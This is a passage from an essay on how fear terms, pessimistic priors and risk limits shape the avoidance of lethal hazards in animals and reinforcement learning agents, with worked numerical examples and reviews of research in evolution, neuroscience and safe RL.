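The pessimist has no fear term, but its prior is equivalent to having seen one death and nine safe visits, so it expects a 10% hazard. The other two agents have a prior equivalent to 0.1 deaths and 9.9 safe visits, so they expect a 1% hazard. One of them has a penalty of 1,000 for dying. The other incurs a fear penalty of 10 whenever it enters, whatever it believes about the danger. The table shows the smallest meal each agent would accept.

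| Agent | At first | After 90 compulsory safe visits | At first, if the known food is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic prior | 12.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Penalty for dying | 12.1 | 2.1 | 10.3 |
| Charge for entering | 12.1 | 11.1 | 10.3 |

Safe visits make the pessimist less reluctant to enter. They have the same effect on the agent with a penalty for dying, because it multiplies that penalty by a shrinking probability of death. Only a penalty for entering keeps its effect after repeated safe visits. The visits have to be compulsory, since an agent that stays away gets no evidence. To tell the pessimist from the agent with a penalty for dying, the experimenter must change the value of the known food. When that food is worth little, the pessimist has little to lose, while the penalty for dying stays at 1,000.

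A prior that changes slowly can look like a fixed charge. An agent whose prior is equivalent to 100 deaths and 900 safe visits also starts at 12.1, and it still demands 11.1 after 90 safe visits. It would need about 9,000 safe visits before its demand fell to 2.0. Shen and Dayan attributed inflexible priors to their timid mice.

People can be slow to give up avoidance too. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, people sacrificed rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. They avoided it less when the rewards were larger and as the task went on, but their avoidance was still surprisingly strong after 324 trials without a shock. A Bayesian learner whose prior was equivalent to one shock and nine safe trials would by then have put the risk at 0.3%. The participants may have had a lasting fear charge or an inflexible prior, or they may have suspected that the shocks would return.

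Another test is whether the agents inspect an option before deciding. Suppose one agent thinks a new option is equally likely to be good or lethal and has a penalty of 9,900 for dying. By the formula above, it refuses the same gambles as an agent with no penalty that is 99% sure the option is lethal. Now suppose both agents can spend one step looking first, and a good option is again worth 120. The agent with the penalty looks because it expects 108.9 from looking and 100 from staying. The agent without the penalty stays because it expects only 99.2 from looking.

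### False alarms without false beliefs

An animal can have frequent false alarms without overestimating danger. Suppose it loses 1 unit by fleeing and 100 by failing to flee from a predator. It should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. At a chance of 2%, 98 alarms in 100 are false, and the animal is right to flee every time. Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why anxiety, pain and vomiting so often seem excessive. Better information reduces false alarms without making the animal less safe.

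Martie Haselton and David Buss's error management theory (2000), which Haselton and Daniel Nettle later extended, applies a related argument to human judgement. When one kind of mistake has much worse consequences than another, natural selection favours making more of the less serious mistakes. It could do this by distorting beliefs or by changing how animals act on accurate ones. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) examined both possibilities with a model and an experiment in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*. They found that unequal consequences in the present lead people to make more of the less serious errors and fewer of the more serious ones. In the model, a cognitive bias could also distort beliefs, but beliefs often still moved in the right direction unless the bias was strong. They conclude that the effects of biased thinking may be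 hard to detect in behaviour.

The harm done by mistakes also affects how carefully an animal should look. In the model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, an animal's readiness to respond depends on the difference between the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed danger. The resources it devotes to telling the two situations apart depend on the sum of those harms. When both mistakes are very harmful, selection can therefore favour sharper senses instead of more fear.

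This supports the case for replacement, because much avoidance that looks excessive requires neither a danger term nor a pessimistic prior. An agent with a correct p of 0.2 refuses the possibly lethal option every time, even though it would be safe four times in five.

### Where a hazard prior comes from

No animal learns from its own death, so information about lethal hazards must come from elsewhere. An animal can watch others die or notice that something new resembles a danger it already knows. Both depend on prior assumptions, such as that what kills a neighbour would kill it too. Natural selection can supply them because it acts on a population, in which some individuals die and others survive.

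Selection adjusts inherited tendencies much as Bayes' rule adjusts beliefs. Suppose bold animals enter a certain kind of cave and timid ones don't. The cave kills 30% of those that enter, and the survivors have 1.2 times as many offspring as timid animals. Bold animals then average 0.84 offspring for each one a timid animal has. Even if only 1% of the population starts out timid, timid animals outnumber bold ones after about 27 generations. If the cave killed only 10%, bold animals would average 1.08 and would spread.

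In this example, selection acts on the combined effect of the hazard and the benefit, so it preserves whatever mechanism produces the successful behaviour, whether that is a pessimistic belief or a penalty. An experimenter who sees only choices can't tell the two apart. Innate fear may therefore be the form in which an animal stores its hazard prior.

Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe the fear of novelty as a pessimistic starting value. They also suggest that an animal might represent serious injury in its model of the world and its body instead of in its reward function. The negative value it assigns to an injury would then approximate the rewards it could no longer obtain. Their review draws on Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis, which listed reward systems as one form of innate knowledge and initial policies, value functions and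 models as another. An animal could inherit fear in either form.

A stored value takes less memory than a full prior, but it leaves out how certain the animal should be. The pessimist and the agent with the stubborn prior both start with a 10% hazard, so a single starting value would be the same for both. The animal would need a separate learning rate to determine how fast its fear should fade. Mahajan and Seymour warn that inherited priors can become harmful if animals apply them too broadly or fail to update them when their surroundings become safer.

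Selection doesn't always favour pessimistic starting values. In *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits*, Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2026) simulated foragers with genetically determined starting estimates of how good each food was. A high estimate encourages a forager to try everything, which is useful in their model because the foods are harmless. The danger comes from predators, which a forager may miss while it is learning about food. Over 1,000 trials, a forager that never stopped learning had a 62% chance of survival, compared with 85% for one that fed by habit and kept watch.

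### Limits on planning, memory and time

Leimar and colleagues' foragers can't learn and keep watch at once, and this kind of limit is the best reason for a separate fear term. Singh, Lewis and Barto argued in 2009 that the best reward function depends on the agent as well as its environments, as Lidayan and colleagues recount. Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the idea for planners with limited foresight, which can sometimes perform better when their designers give them rewards that differ from the true objective.

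As before, a far-sighted agent refuses the single meal worth 5 with a 10% chance of being fatal, while a planner that looks one step ahead values it at 4.5 and eats. If the designer adds a penalty of 99 for dying, the planner values the meal at 4.5 − 9.9 = −5.4 and refuses it. The penalty accounts for the future that the planner ignores. A far-sighted agent already accounts for that future, so the same penalty would count it twice and raise the smallest meal the agent would accept from 12.1 to 23.1. The right penalty therefore depends on how far ahead the agent plans as well as on the danger.

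Memory can also be a limitation. In a test by Lipton and colleagues, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the edge. A standard deep Q-network quickly learned to stop in time, but with further training it went back to always moving uphill and kept dying periodically. Networks with the learned fear penalty all stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing the standard network its past catastrophes more often didn't help. An agent that kept a permanent count of every outcome wouldn't forget catastrophes this way.

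Lipton and colleagues also showed that, with rewards between 0 and 1, an accurate fear signal lowers the average reward by at most λε, where λ is the fear factor and ε is an upper bound on the probability that the best policy is in a danger zone. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, that is at most 0.04 per step. The bound is useless if the best policy often has to enter the danger zone. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues this approach, treating fear as a reward that the agent generates internally.

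A separate alarm may also be faster. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts Nesse's example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. The impala could investigate, but that takes time. Suppose its future is worth 100, fleeing always succeeds but reduces that value by 1, and a lion would catch the impala half the time if it stopped to investigate. Investigating is then better only if the chance of a lion is below about 2%. A Bayes-optimal impala that allowed for the delay would flee too, so the need for speed justifies a ready-made response but not necessarily a new term in the objective.

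### A separate fear system in people

Animals seem to have a partly separate system for learning about threats. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts harm and then reacts to the cue automatically, for instance by withdrawing. In instrumental learning, it learns which actions lead to good results. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined the two in a simulated agent. Its instrumental system learned from both rewards and punishments, while its Pavlovian fear system learned only from punishments and pushed the agent to withdraw. A weight ω set the fear system's influence.

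They tested the agent in a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 on painful squares. A moderate fixed ω reduced total pain over 1,000 episodes, but the agent took more steps to reach the goal. At ω = 0.9, it did badly on both measures because it often failed to find the goal. The best compromise was a flexible ω that rose when outcomes were surprising and fell as they became predictable. It kept the agent almost as safe as a fixed ω of 0.5 did, with fewer steps.

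In a T-shaped maze, the fear system could also make the agent give up a larger reward. The left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward involved at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better. Without the fear system, the agent chose the two arms about equally often. With it, the agent tended to choose the smaller reward. Mahajan and colleagues call the record of punishment "un-erasable" because later rewards can't cancel it. A Bayesian agent that counts outcomes also keeps its record of harm, but weighs it against the rewards when choosing.

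They then tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, participants saw a jellyfish and had to touch it or pull back, and the wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice did not affect the outcome in the first half of the experiment. If people used a flexible fear system, they should have withdrawn more readily while the outcomes were uncontrollable. Choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect, but a model with a flexible ω fit the data better than one with a fixed ω or no fear system. The evidence for a flexible fear system therefore comes from comparing models.

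Mahajan and colleagues say their results don't show that a separate fear system is necessary, since an instrumental system that was more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly. Their simulations also compare the fear system with an ordinary trial-and-error learner, not a Bayes-optimal planner. The simulated agent has an innate withdrawal response but has to learn which places are painful, so its fear system can't protect it from a lethal place on the first visit.

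The flexible weight ω makes fear fade with experience, much as a posterior does, but it depends on surprise rather than danger. If a place hurts the agent the same way every time, the prediction errors shrink and so does ω. The instrumental system then has to keep the agent away.

### Dangers missing from the model

A prior can't protect an agent from a danger that appears in none of the worlds the agent considers. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses a closely related problem, in which the designers can't list every bad outcome but the agent considers a very large set of worlds. The agent selects worlds from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected return across the selected worlds is highest.

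Suppose β is 0.95. If the new option has a 4% chance of being lethal, the good world's probability alone exceeds 95%, so the agent ignores the lethal world and enters. If the chance is 6%, the agent has to include the lethal world, and it stays out. This kind of pessimism fails the two-bush test because the agent makes the same choices when a bad option is merely empty. The worst case is then 99, which is still less than the 100 it gets by staying.

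Like the Mentee agent described earlier, this agent can defer to a mentor, does so less and less often, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. To decide whether to defer, it samples a possible world and a possible mentor from its beliefs and compares the return that mentor would get in that world with its own worst-case value. Cohen and Hutter also prove that designers can choose the set of worlds and β so that the agent almost certainly never causes an event of a given class unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers don't have to specify the event. The proof requires the true world to be among those the agent considers, and computing the agent's behaviour exactly is intractable.

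By Wald's theorem, if the pessimistic agent's policy is admissible in a particular problem, some prior would produce the same policy in that problem. A different problem might need a different prior, because the worst world depends on the plans available.

Other researchers keep the prior and add an explicit limit on risk. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) gives an agent a prior in the form of counts over where each action leads. The agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, and it estimates the chance of entering one within a few steps if it acts as safely as possible after its next move. It also estimates the variance of its belief about this risk, and uses the mean and variance to calculate an upper bound that the true risk probably doesn't exceed. It avoids actions for which this bound is too high.

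An agent with a risk limit can treat two caves differently even when their average hazard is the same. With counts of one death and nine survivals, the average hazard is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.09. The inequality that Mitta and colleagues use then implies that the hazard is below about 0.37 with at least 90% confidence. With counts of 100 and 900, that bound falls to about 0.13. An agent that tolerates a risk of 0.2 would therefore enter only the better-known cave. With the same priors but no risk limit, a Bayes-optimal agent that can return to the cave prefers the less familiar one, as in the earlier cave example.

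### A fear signal that doesn't change the best choice

A designer may want a fear signal that helps an imperfect learner without changing which behaviour is best. Adding γφ(h′) − φ(h) to the reward at each step leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as explained earlier. Lidayan and colleagues prove that no other form of added reward can guarantee this in every Bayes-adaptive problem. The potential φ depends on the agent's history, so it can depend on the agent's beliefs.

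Suppose φ is −10 in a frightening place and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, entering adds −9.9 to the agent's reward and leaving adds 10. Discounted by one step, the relief on leaving cancels the fear on entering. A penalty of 10 for entering, with no relief afterwards, doesn't have this form. It doesn't change a far-sighted agent's decision when the option has a 1% chance of being lethal, since entering is still worth about 109. At a 10% chance, it lowers the value of entering from 108 to 98, and the agent wrongly stays at home.

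To prove that no other form works, Lidayan and colleagues construct a world for any signal that departs from the required form. In that world, one action earns slightly more real reward than a second, but the departure favours the second by twice that difference, so the agent's preference reverses. In other worlds, the same signal may leave the best choice unchanged.

A fear term based on a potential can also penalize death without counting it twice. For example, the potential φ can be 100 while the agent is alive, which is the value of its future with the known food, and 0 once it is dead. The term then subtracts 1 for each step the agent survives and 100 for a fatal step. A one-step planner now values the possibly fatal meal at −6.4 and the known food at 0, so it correctly refuses the meal. The penalties have a total discounted value of −100 whether the agent lives or dies, so they don't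 affect a far-sighted agent's choice.

The one-step planner chooses correctly because 100 is the true value of its future. Lidayan and colleagues also bound the loss for a planner that optimises over only k steps with any potential:

loss ≤ 2γᵏ [φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ)]

Here φ_max and R_max are the largest absolute values of the potential and the reward. With φ_max = 100, R_max = 5 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most about 0.05 for a planner that looks 1,000 steps ahead. For one that looks 100 steps ahead, the bound on the loss is about 436, more than four times what the known food is worth. A short-sighted planner therefore needs a potential close to the true value of its future, and that potential has to come from natural selection, a designer or earlier learning.
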